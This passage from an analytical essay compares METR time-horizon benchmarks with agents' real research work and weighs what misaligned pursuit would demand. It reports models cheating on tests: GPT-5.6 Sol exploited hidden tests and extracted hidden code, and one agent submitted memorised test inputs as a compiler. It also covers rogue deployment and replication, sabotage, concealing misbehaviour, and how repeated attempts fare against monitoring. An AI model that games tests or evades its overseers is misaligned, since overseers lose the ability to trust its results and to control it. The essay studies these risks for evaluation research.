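The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's benchmark figure of 8.8 hours extrapolates from that by a factor of 2.2. The figure is fairly moderate, since newer models are very likely better than Mythos Preview and seven months of growth at METR's recent pace would have taken the horizon past 13 hours. But nobody has checked it by running the newer models on long enough tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

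At 80% success, the measured 4 hours is 15 times the 16 minutes on real work. At 50% success, METR put Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and the two-band fit gives 2.2 hours for OpenAI's tasks, a gap of only about seven times. The gap is about twice as large at 80% because success falls off more gradually with task length on OpenAI's tasks. The 50% horizon on those tasks is eight times the 80% horizon, compared with four times for Mythos Preview on METR's suite.

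OpenAI's mixture of tasks may explain the flatter curve. Suppose a fifth of requests are of a kind that agents complete only 25% of the time, however long the task is. Agents would then have to complete 94% of everything else to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon would be very short even if they could complete most of the other tasks that take hours.

### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Some requests can't succeed. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in a system the agent can't reach, or try an idea that turns out not to work. Most of METR's tasks have a known solution because a person has completed them, but no one has had people attempt OpenAI's requests for comparison.

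Impossible requests limit the success rate an agent can reach. If they make up 20% of all requests, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. As an agent improves, its success rate levels off near that limit on short tasks but keeps rising on long ones. This flattens the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and the 80% horizon can appear to stall.

The table shows the two-band fit redone after removing an assumed share of impossible requests from each band. Each band's share is the same in March and October, and the shares are illustrative.

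| Share of requests that were impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

If one request in five is impossible, most of the apparent stagnation disappears. The level changes less, by a factor of 2.7 in October. Naam's 16 minutes already includes some correction for impossible requests, so it would be wrong to apply this factor to his figure as well. He says the uncertainty in his adjustment does not much affect his conclusions. That seems right for his claim of a large gap at 80%, but the uncertainty matters more for his claim of slow growth, because even a constant share of impossible requests can hide growth.

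### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI's sample also includes only tasks that someone chose to give an agent. According to Infobae, the company warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

The September report shows how success rates could rise without agents improving. It sorted the text that agents produced by type of work and found notable increases between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the November data. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference coding. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests and inference coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 30% to 47%, nearly as large a rise as OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. Sorting tasks by length prevents this only if the mix of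 work within each length band stays the same.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. As they trust agents more, they may also try harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate down even as the agents improve. A researcher who already has four agents running needs little extra attention to start a fifth on a task it will probably fail.

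METR's fixed suite avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks. An AI company could do something similar by saving a random sample of past requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running each new model on them. The results would still cover only work that people chose to delegate, but a change in the success rate would come from the models.

### An insider's hour and a newcomer's hour

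The two sides of Naam's comparison may use different measures of human time even for the same task, because METR times people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of issues from METR's own code, where no model could have seen the answers in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

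If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take, they need to be converted before they can be compared with METR's. The table applies METR's range to Naam's figures, using the geometric midpoint for the middle row.

| Newcomer's time ÷ insider's time | OpenAI's 80% horizon in newcomer time | Gap left at OpenAI | Google's 80% horizon in newcomer time | Gap left at Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
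| 1 (no conversion) | 16 minutes | 33 times | 9 minutes | 41 times |
| 5 | 80 minutes | 6.6 times | 45 minutes | 8.2 times |
| 9.5 | 2.5 hours | 3.5 times | 1.4 hours | 4.3 times |
| 18 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 times | 2.7 hours | 2.3 times |

Naam accounts for this difference but says the gaps are larger than the factor of ten he allows for it. He is right on his own figures, since even the top of METR's range leaves a gap of 1.8 times. But that remaining gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, and smaller than the factor of 2.2 that comes from extrapolating the benchmark. At 50% success, the measured gap of about seven times is well inside METR's range.

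For context to explain this much, OpenAI's estimates would have to be in insider time. The September report describes them only as the time a human would take. An AI system that estimates this from a session might base its estimate on the researcher who made the request, or on a competent engineer who has never seen the code. In the second case, the estimates are already in newcomer time, and context explains none of the gap. The estimates could also be too long, as a model's usually were for METR's staff transcripts. If so, the true horizon at OpenAI is shorter than 16 minutes.

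The ratio from METR's code would also have to apply to tasks of the relevant length in OpenAI's research. A newcomer probably spends most of the extra time finding their way around, which takes about as long for a small task as for a large one. If that takes two hours, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes takes a newcomer 8.5 times as long, but one that takes an insider eight hours takes a newcomer only 1.25 times as long. Context could then account for much of the gap at 80% success but rather little at 50%, where the tasks take an insider more than two hours.

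Finally, the agents would have to be in roughly a newcomer's position. METR's result suggests that they were in 2025, but a company can give its agents internal documentation and records of earlier work. The better it does this, the less an agent's failure can be excused by its being new.

Stricter standards may also explain some of the gap. If OpenAI's classifier counts work as successful only when the researcher could use it, its results are closer to the maintainers' judgements than to METR's automatic tests. Under one assumption, the maintainer study implied a horizon about a third as long. Multiplying that factor of three by the low end of the context range would account for a factor of 15, but the two corrections overlap, because a newcomer is also more likely to break a project's unwritten rules. There are enough plausible corrections to explain all of Naam's gap, but it is hard to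 tell which are right. Timing both the researchers who requested the work and skilled outsiders on a few dozen of OpenAI's tasks would be more informative than further estimates.

Which scale to use also depends on the question. Estimating how much of an experienced researcher's work an agent can take over requires insider time, and on that scale a 16-minute horizon would be a real limitation whatever its cause. Newcomer time is probably the better guide to coherence. Contractors spend some of their extra hours reading, searching and correcting wrong guesses about how the system works, and an agent without context has to do the same while keeping track of its goal.

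## Where might benchmarks understate what agents can do?

The figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in ordinary research work. But there is also a serious case that horizons understate agents' abilities. METR's suite had very few tasks long enough to test the best models of early 2026, and its usual scoring gives no credit when a model breaks the rules to get a result. Agents have also finished a few software projects that would take a person weeks. If those projects are a fair guide, an agent could sustain much longer work than its published horizon suggests.

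### Too few long tasks

A task suite can measure a model's time horizon well only if it includes some tasks the model usually solves and some it usually fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, which left little to put an upper limit on the estimate.

METR had already added longer tasks in January, when it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The update expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed longer ones.

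Five tasks are too few to measure a long time horizon precisely. On the curve from the earlier worked example, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 46% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 48-hour horizon and the same slope should solve 66%. On five tasks, those rates give an average of 2.3 and 3.3 successes, so a fourfold difference in horizon changes the expected result by only one task. The 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours help more, but even there the two models would differ by only about five successes. Running each task more often adds little, because a model tends to solve a particular task nearly every time or hardly ever.

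This uncertainty is greater on the high side. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than five times the central estimate, and the bottom is a little under half of it. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only establish that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

A shortage of long tasks makes an underestimate harder to detect, but doesn't show that there is one. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks over eight hours and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. So the shortage had not badly distorted the figures for those models. The shortage matters most for models whose time horizons are close to or longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

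The much longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues raised the ceiling on what the benchmark can measure, but their lengths are estimates, so the update replaces one source of error with another. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the update's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. A longer suite can therefore show that agents are better at checkable work than shorter tests suggested, while also exposing weaknesses in other work that those tests missed.

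### When the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using forbidden methods, instead of solving the task within its constraints. In one example, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

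The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

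How researchers count cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if researchers drop those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. With the slope used above, these rates imply horizons of about 5, 40 and 208 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they all depend on how well METR detects cheating. Dropping the suspect runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure reliably. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so even the usual method partly measures how a model responds to the instructions.

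METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from the long-term trend and benchmark scores. It believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This check was not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the scores and had the right to approve METR's post. METR says OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions.

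An employer would usually want cheating to count as failure. But the risk argument concerns an agent that pursues an outcome and may disregard the rules, and every way of scoring cheating by such an agent rests on a doubtful assumption.

The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated may have been able to do the work and just found a quicker way. In that case, the estimate is too low. It isn't a strict lower bound, though, because METR counted any cheating it missed as success.

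Dropping the runs in which the model cheated makes sense only if it would otherwise have done as well on them as on the others. That is a reasonable assumption if the model cheats whenever it notices a loophole. But if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of those runs without cheating, and the 71-hour estimate is too high.

Counting cheating as success assumes that the shortcut achieves the agent's goal. Access to the hidden tests is much more useful to an agent that only needs to pass an inspection than to one that needs a working program. The 270-hour figure is also based on the time a person needs for the honest solution, although nobody timed people looking for the exploit. If a person could find the loophole in an hour, using it to pass a 40-hour task shows an hour's worth of ability, and perhaps very little coherence. METR could learn more about an agent like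 this by timing skilled people who are also free to cheat.

*SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 30 programming tasks, gives another reason not to treat a passed check as a finished project. Its tasks range from a small parser to an entire operating-system kernel. Every leading agent tested passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler. These results suggest that visible tests become a less reliable guide to whether software works as projects get larger.

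### Weeks of work with a precise specification

The best evidence that measured time horizons are too low comes from large projects with hidden tests. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 target programs include data tools, interpreters, cryptography software and software for biologists.

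Many other coding benchmarks limit each attempt to about $1 to $10 of computing, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. An agent that stops because it reaches that limit will look less capable than it is. On the MirrorCode leaderboard, by contrast, each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, the human work would cost $12,000 to $102,000, roughly 50 to 400 times as much as the agent. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they did not solve the task, but the one failure was an unusual case in a rarely used command.

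One success on a project of this size doesn't contradict a 12-hour horizon, because the same curve predicts a 25% chance of success on a two-week task and 8% on a 17-week task. But the result was not isolated. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 leads the benchmark with 56%. That score can't be converted directly into a horizon for week-long work, because the 25 programs include small ones and nobody has timed people on the whole set.

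The 19 days in that headline are the agent's own working time, which makes them more direct evidence of persistence than any time horizon. The run cost $2,600 and had no human intervention. However, Epoch AI uses it to illustrate the scale of the budget, not as an example of a solved task, and every model failed the most complex programs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the hardest tasks remain unsolved (Clark (2026), *Import AI 466*). Working for 19 days doesn't by itself show whether an agent is making steady progress or is stuck.

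Memorisation could account for some of the success, because the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents recreated several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

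People also did an important part of the work before the agent started. They chose a program, decided which of its functions counted and prepared the tests. The original program then determined everything the new one should do. In an ordinary software project, people have to decide this as they go, and they often change their minds.

This may explain why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's usual tasks. METR has suggested that the precise specification helps, and that AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. METR had wanted longer tasks for its suite, but MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the existing tasks. So the results show that horizon estimates can be far too low for this kind of work, but not that they are too low in general.

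### Why cheap checks help

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues more generally that agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. MirrorCode fits this description closely.

Quick checks stop mistakes from building up. The agent in the earlier example, which got each step right 99% of the time but repaired nothing, finished a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a test lets it catch and repair nine out of ten mistakes, it finishes that task 90% of the time, even though it still gets 1% of steps wrong at first. It also finishes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, which it would almost never do without the test.

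Noticing and repairing mistakes is part of coherence, so these results are evidence that agents have some. But a good test suite also makes it easier to stay coherent. An agent that has forgotten what it did last week can run the tests, see what still fails and start there. It needs less of a long-term plan because the failing tests show what work remains. These results don't show how well the same agent would do without the tests.

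The claim is plausible, though the earlier search for task features in METR's fairly uniform suite found almost no support for it. The large projects are also a selected group, because people are more likely to publicise a week-long project that worked than one they abandoned. A benchmark such as MirrorCode is useful because it records the failures too.

A much-discussed example from outside benchmarks is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how agents ported it to another programming language, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. As in a MirrorCode task, the existing program shows what the new one should do. A port is easier than a MirrorCode task in that the agents can read the original code, but harder in that people have to be able to maintain the result.

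Supervision makes the Bun port weaker evidence about what an agent can do alone. We can't tell from the description whether the engineer did little more than keep the agents running or caught the few mistakes that would have ruined the project. Eleven days is a short time for one person to port a large program, so the case is good evidence of uplift. To learn about coherence, we would also need to know how often the engineer intervened and what would have happened without those interventions.

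### A clear score is not enough

Checkability alone does not seem to be enough for agents to do well over long periods. The NanoGPT speedrun has a clear numerical score, but METR's agents made only small gains on it. In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

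Each of the six models started from a version of the program that already trained in about 86 seconds, and had up to five days to spend its $10,000. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains had been noise, to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. By comparison, METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun.

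Even if an agent beats a person for the first $1,000, running it again for another $1,000 doesn't produce the same gains again. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but on a second attempt it finds the same branches bare. A person is slower at first but can keep going by reaching higher. The better models did continue to improve as they spent thousands of dollars, but each further gain cost more than the last.

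The dollar figures are very sensitive to the cost of human progress, which METR estimated from interviews and a language model's guesses.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's main estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These figures also count changes that the project would refuse. The speedrun's maintainer would accept changes that account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. That leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. By METR's main estimate, a person could produce these for around $2,250 and $1,250.

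The agents' behaviour fits the shortage of new ideas noted earlier. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, but most were different combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". It did find one good improvement by studying its training logs to see where time was going. Human contributors also found ideas scarce, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

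Some of the agents' persistence came from METR's software, which prompted them to continue until they had used a large number of tokens. METR did this because agents often declare that they have finished before trying very hard. So five days of activity on the speedrun is weaker evidence of coherence than it first appears, even though nobody directed the agents' experiments.

There are other explanations for the low horizons. Training times vary from run to run, so the score is noisier than a MirrorCode test, and an agent can waste effort responding to chance variation. METR's set-up was probably inefficient too, as experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have greatly changed the horizons or the largest speed-up. The starting version already included some AI-made improvements, so fewer easy gains were left. The Decoder adds that METR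 did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so newer models might do considerably better.

The results look less discouraging when converted to hours. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work and $2,300 buys 15, which is close to the time horizons of the best models from earlier in the year. These are also hours of experienced contributors' time, and one of them needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the project. METR warns that converting dollars to hours is awkward when experiments make up so much of the cost, but the speedrun gives little reason to think that time horizons are too long for this kind of work. It does show that agents can't do weeks of work on every task with a clear score, as they can in MirrorCode.

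## What would misaligned pursuit demand that benchmarks do not test?

In every result so far, someone gave the agent its task, and a person or a program decided whether the agent had done it. An AI system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it would work under different conditions, some harder than anything in METR's suite or in an ordinary job, and others much easier. The table compares the conditions, assuming that a company has deployed the agent for ordinary work and the agent also has an unintended goal.

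| Demand | Benchmark task | Paid work | Misaligned pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who react | Very rare | Occasional | Likely once anyone suspects |
| Mistakes that nobody can undo | Rare | Common, but colleagues help | Common, with no help |
| Judging whether the work is right | A program does it | A reviewer or client does it | The agent has to do it |
| Scarce resources | Supplied | Supplied within a budget | Obtained or diverted |
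| Continuity | Hours or days | Months, with handovers | Possibly months, across many sessions |
| Avoiding detection | None | None | Throughout |
| A reviewer's taste | Mostly untested | Strict | Matters only where the work is cover |
| Choice of task and moment | None | Little | Wide |
| Repeated attempts | Each one scored separately | Limited by the client's patience | As many as go unnoticed |
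| Partial success | Usually counts as failure | Usually needs more work | May do most of the harm |
| Context | Little | Grows on the job | Grows on the job |

The upper rows overlap with METR's messiness factors. The lower rows are why a poor record in paid work is not reassuring by itself.

### Harder than a test

When an agent acts against people's wishes, they can cut off its access, change the systems it relies on and search for whatever else it has done, which may make its next step harder. In its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected that an AI trying to survive outside human control would need to reliably carry out much more complex operations than current agents could manage, partly because police and fraud investigators might be looking for it.

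Irreversible mistakes matter more as a project gets longer, but few of METR's tasks carry the risk of one. If a plan takes 26 weeks and each week carries a 10% chance of a fatal mistake, the agent will finish without one about 6% of the time. If the weekly risk is 2%, it will do so about 59% of the time.

The agent would also lose the easy checks that helped it on MirrorCode, because an unintended goal has no test suite. It would have to judge for itself whether a step had worked and whether anyone had noticed. Someone paid for the computing in the MirrorCode runs, but an agent working without permission would have to obtain computing elsewhere or divert it from its assigned work.

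Continuity over months is even harder to assess. Sessions end and companies replace their models every few months, so a misaligned goal would have to persist in notes that people might read, or in a successor that happened to share it. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warns against speculating about horizons of months or years, because it isn't clear which tasks a suite should include to measure them. Different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends.

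A long project is also likely to mix several kinds of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 12-hour horizon in software might never get past a step that takes a person ten minutes, unless it could avoid the step or get someone else to do it. In an extreme case from Kwa's note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

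### Easier than a job

A misaligned agent doesn't need to write documentation that a maintainer would like, unless it is using the work as cover. If it has to keep its job to keep its access, it must meet all the employer's unstated standards while also pursuing its misaligned goal. An agent that needs access only briefly can ignore most of those standards.

A misaligned agent can also choose what to attempt. An employee has to fix the bug that the customer reported, but an agent with a broad goal may have many possible routes and no deadline. This could matter a great deal if agents reliably solve some tasks and reliably fail others, as METR's repeated runs suggest. An agent that can complete a particular third of week-long tasks would nearly always succeed if it could recognise those tasks and didn't need to do any others. Both conditions are hard to meet. Agents often say they have finished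 when they haven't, which suggests they may not know their own limits well, and some plans have an unavoidable step that the agent may be unable to do.

Partial success is also worth more to a misaligned agent. A company that wants its records moved to a new database gets little from a job that stops at 60%, but an agent trying to destroy those records would have done most of the damage by then. Time horizon measurements count a mostly finished task as a failure.

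METR tests agents as newcomers, but an agent working inside a company would pick up context through its ordinary assignments, at least if its operators gave it some form of memory. After months on the company's systems, it would no longer be a newcomer, and the time horizon METR measures could be a poor guide to what it can do there.

### Twenty attempts

Repeated attempts can matter more than any of these, but their value depends on what a failure costs. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

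1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% chance per attempt, twenty free attempts succeed 88% of the time. Now suppose that each failure carries a probability q that the operators stop the agent for good. The agent gets another attempt only if it fails and nobody stops it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). With no limit on the number of attempts, its chance of eventual success is:

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

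For p = 10% and q = 30%, that is 0.1 / 0.37, or about 27%. A limit of twenty attempts makes almost no difference, because by then the agent will nearly always have succeeded or the operators will have stopped it.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | 2% success per attempt | 10% success per attempt | 50% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 30% | 83% | 99% |
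| 5% | 22% | 66% | 95% |
| 10% | 16% | 52% | 91% |
| 30% | 6% | 27% | 77% |
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

These figures all allow up to twenty attempts. Good monitoring helps most against weak agents. A 30% chance of stopping an agent after each failure cuts the success rate of the weakest agent in the table to a fifth, but the strongest agent still succeeds more than three-quarters of the time, often on the first attempt.

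The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to say what horizon a threat would need. The next table uses the success curve from the earlier example, for a model with a 12-hour horizon, to show how long a task the model could attempt under different conditions.

| Conditions | Success needed per attempt | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 90% chance of success | 90% | 18 minutes |
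| One attempt, even chance | 50% | 12 hours |
| Unlimited attempts, 30% chance that each failure ends the effort, even chance overall | 23% | About 90 hours |
| Twenty free attempts, even chance overall | 3.4% | Over 3,000 hours |

The last figure, more than 18 months of work, is not credible because it extends the curve a hundred times beyond the longest task in the original suite. The range is still informative because the model is the same in every row.

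The attempts may also not be independent. If a 10% success rate means that an agent can succeed at one target in ten, then twenty attempts on the same target have only a 10% chance of producing any success. Trying twenty different targets brings the chance back to 88%. An agent would therefore gain much more from trying different targets than from retrying the same one.

### How evaluators have argued from horizons to risk

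METR has used time horizons to argue that particular models were safe enough, including GPT-5 in August 2025, when the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward in assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control. It also explains that METR did not rely on the measured horizon alone. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead.

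METR followed the same approach in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two developments that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain the resources to run independently of people and prevent anyone from shutting them down. METR then asked what time horizon OpenAI's models might reach within six months, and whether that would be enough for either development.

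The new model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected it forward using the growth of OpenAI's earlier models, allowing for the fact that the company may have used similar models internally before release. The 97.5th percentile of the results, which METR treated as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours fell short of what either threat required.

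For the research threat, the reason was reliability. METR expected that agents with a 20-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon around four times shorter, so they would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks and people would have to check their work. If checking and correcting code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, people who check everything can't become ten times as fast.

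METR also made an unquantified allowance for the gap between tests and real work. It treated the benchmark horizon as a rough upper bound on real ability, because agents that solved hour-long coding problems were making catastrophic errors when they tried to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. This allowance is reasonable for threats that need sustained reliability, but less safe for those that need only one success in many attempts. The freedom to choose when to act would help an agent most with sabotage. METR acknowledged that an AI might contribute to a takeover without either precursor, by sabotaging work at the company that built it, but left that risk mostly outside the assessment.

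Within the projection's six months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. That doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI's models, but it shows that the 20-hour figure left little margin. By June 2026, the same reasoning could not have settled the matter for OpenAI either, because METR had no reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR used other evidence to conclude that the model would not allow fully automated AI research. It said it tested capability rather than alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. METR found it reassuring that people had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because they would probably notice more serious tendencies too. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this, since the model might have learned to hide it.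 This makes it hard to say what evidence of good behaviour would be enough.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a risk much closer to misaligned pursuit. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and considered whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. The exercise was not a full independent audit, because the companies could redact information or leave without anyone announcing it.

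This approach separates the ability to start a deployment from the ability to keep it going, whereas a time horizon combines the two. Starting one may need only a short opportunity and some luck. Keeping it going involves most of the items in the upper rows of the comparison at the start of this section.

### An explicit allowance for the gap

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has tried to quantify the gap between benchmarks and real work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's horizon trend. The other, "benchmarks-and-gaps", first forecasts when AI will reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, METR's suite of machine-learning research problems. It then adds the time needed to get from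 there to a system that can handle the company's real work.

The allowance is therefore a delay, so it is easier to test than METR's unspecified margin. If agents reach the ceiling but still can't do the real work after the stated time, the forecasters were wrong about the gap.

Another way to make an allowance is to require a very long horizon. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) notes that AI Futures is willing to extrapolate the 80% horizon to somewhere between about 3 and 125 years. That range spans about 5.4 doublings, so its two ends are less than two years apart at four months per doubling and about three years apart at seven months. The shape of the growth matters more. METR says that one parameter in the AI Futures model, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before, can move the forecast arrival of the first fully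 automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Neither kind of allowance applies directly to misaligned pursuit. A superhuman coder has to do everything the best engineer does, while a misaligned agent can skip whatever its goal doesn't require. But the agent may also have to work against people trying to stop it, which the engineer doesn't.

### Random error or a wrong goal?

So far, this comparison has taken for granted that an AI could hold on to an unintended goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give evidence that the failures of AI models are often too inconsistent for that. They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the resulting error into two parts:

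error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that is wrong in a different way each time has an error-incoherence close to 1.

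Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models) on science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench coding tasks and questions about risky AI behaviour. Error-incoherence increased as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially less consistent.

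Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were either equally consistent or less so, and the decline was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

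Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, benchmark time horizons overstate the danger of misaligned pursuit, because an agent whose errors are inconsistent is unlikely to keep working toward one harmful goal.

This reading needs care because error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, and that share can rise while behaviour becomes more consistent. Suppose error falls from 0.40 in an older model to 0.10 in a newer one, while the share due to variance rises from 30% to 60%. Variance has then halved, from 0.12 to 0.06. The newer model scores as more incoherent, but its users would see fewer erratic results.

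The measure also doesn't identify goals. In the coding experiments, the target is to pass every unit test. For a single test that the agent passes in a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p, the pass rate. An agent that fails every time scores 0 whether it can't write the code or is pursuing something else. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in twenty, at a carefully chosen moment, would score 95%, which is almost complete incoherence on this measure.

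This arithmetic doesn't explain the difference between long and short runs, which had similar average scores. That difference is decent evidence that an agent becomes less predictable as it does more. But selective misbehaviour is one of the things that would worry people most, and an experiment that measures scatter around a correct answer isn't designed to find it.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit: their tasks had clear targets, so what the training rewarded differed little from what its designers intended. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the part of the bias caused by this mismatch would come to dominate as models improve. An agent could then become more consistent at the wrong task. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important.

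Hägele and colleagues also found that when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If an error of 1.0 is 0.3 bias and 0.7 variance, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to about 0.09 and error-incoherence from 70% to 23%. An agent can do something similar by drafting several plans and comparing them, but not, as they point out, with an action it can take only once. So their findings on error-incoherence apply most directly to plans with many irreversible steps, and least to an agent that can prepare for a long time and act briefly.

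### Three ways to read a horizon

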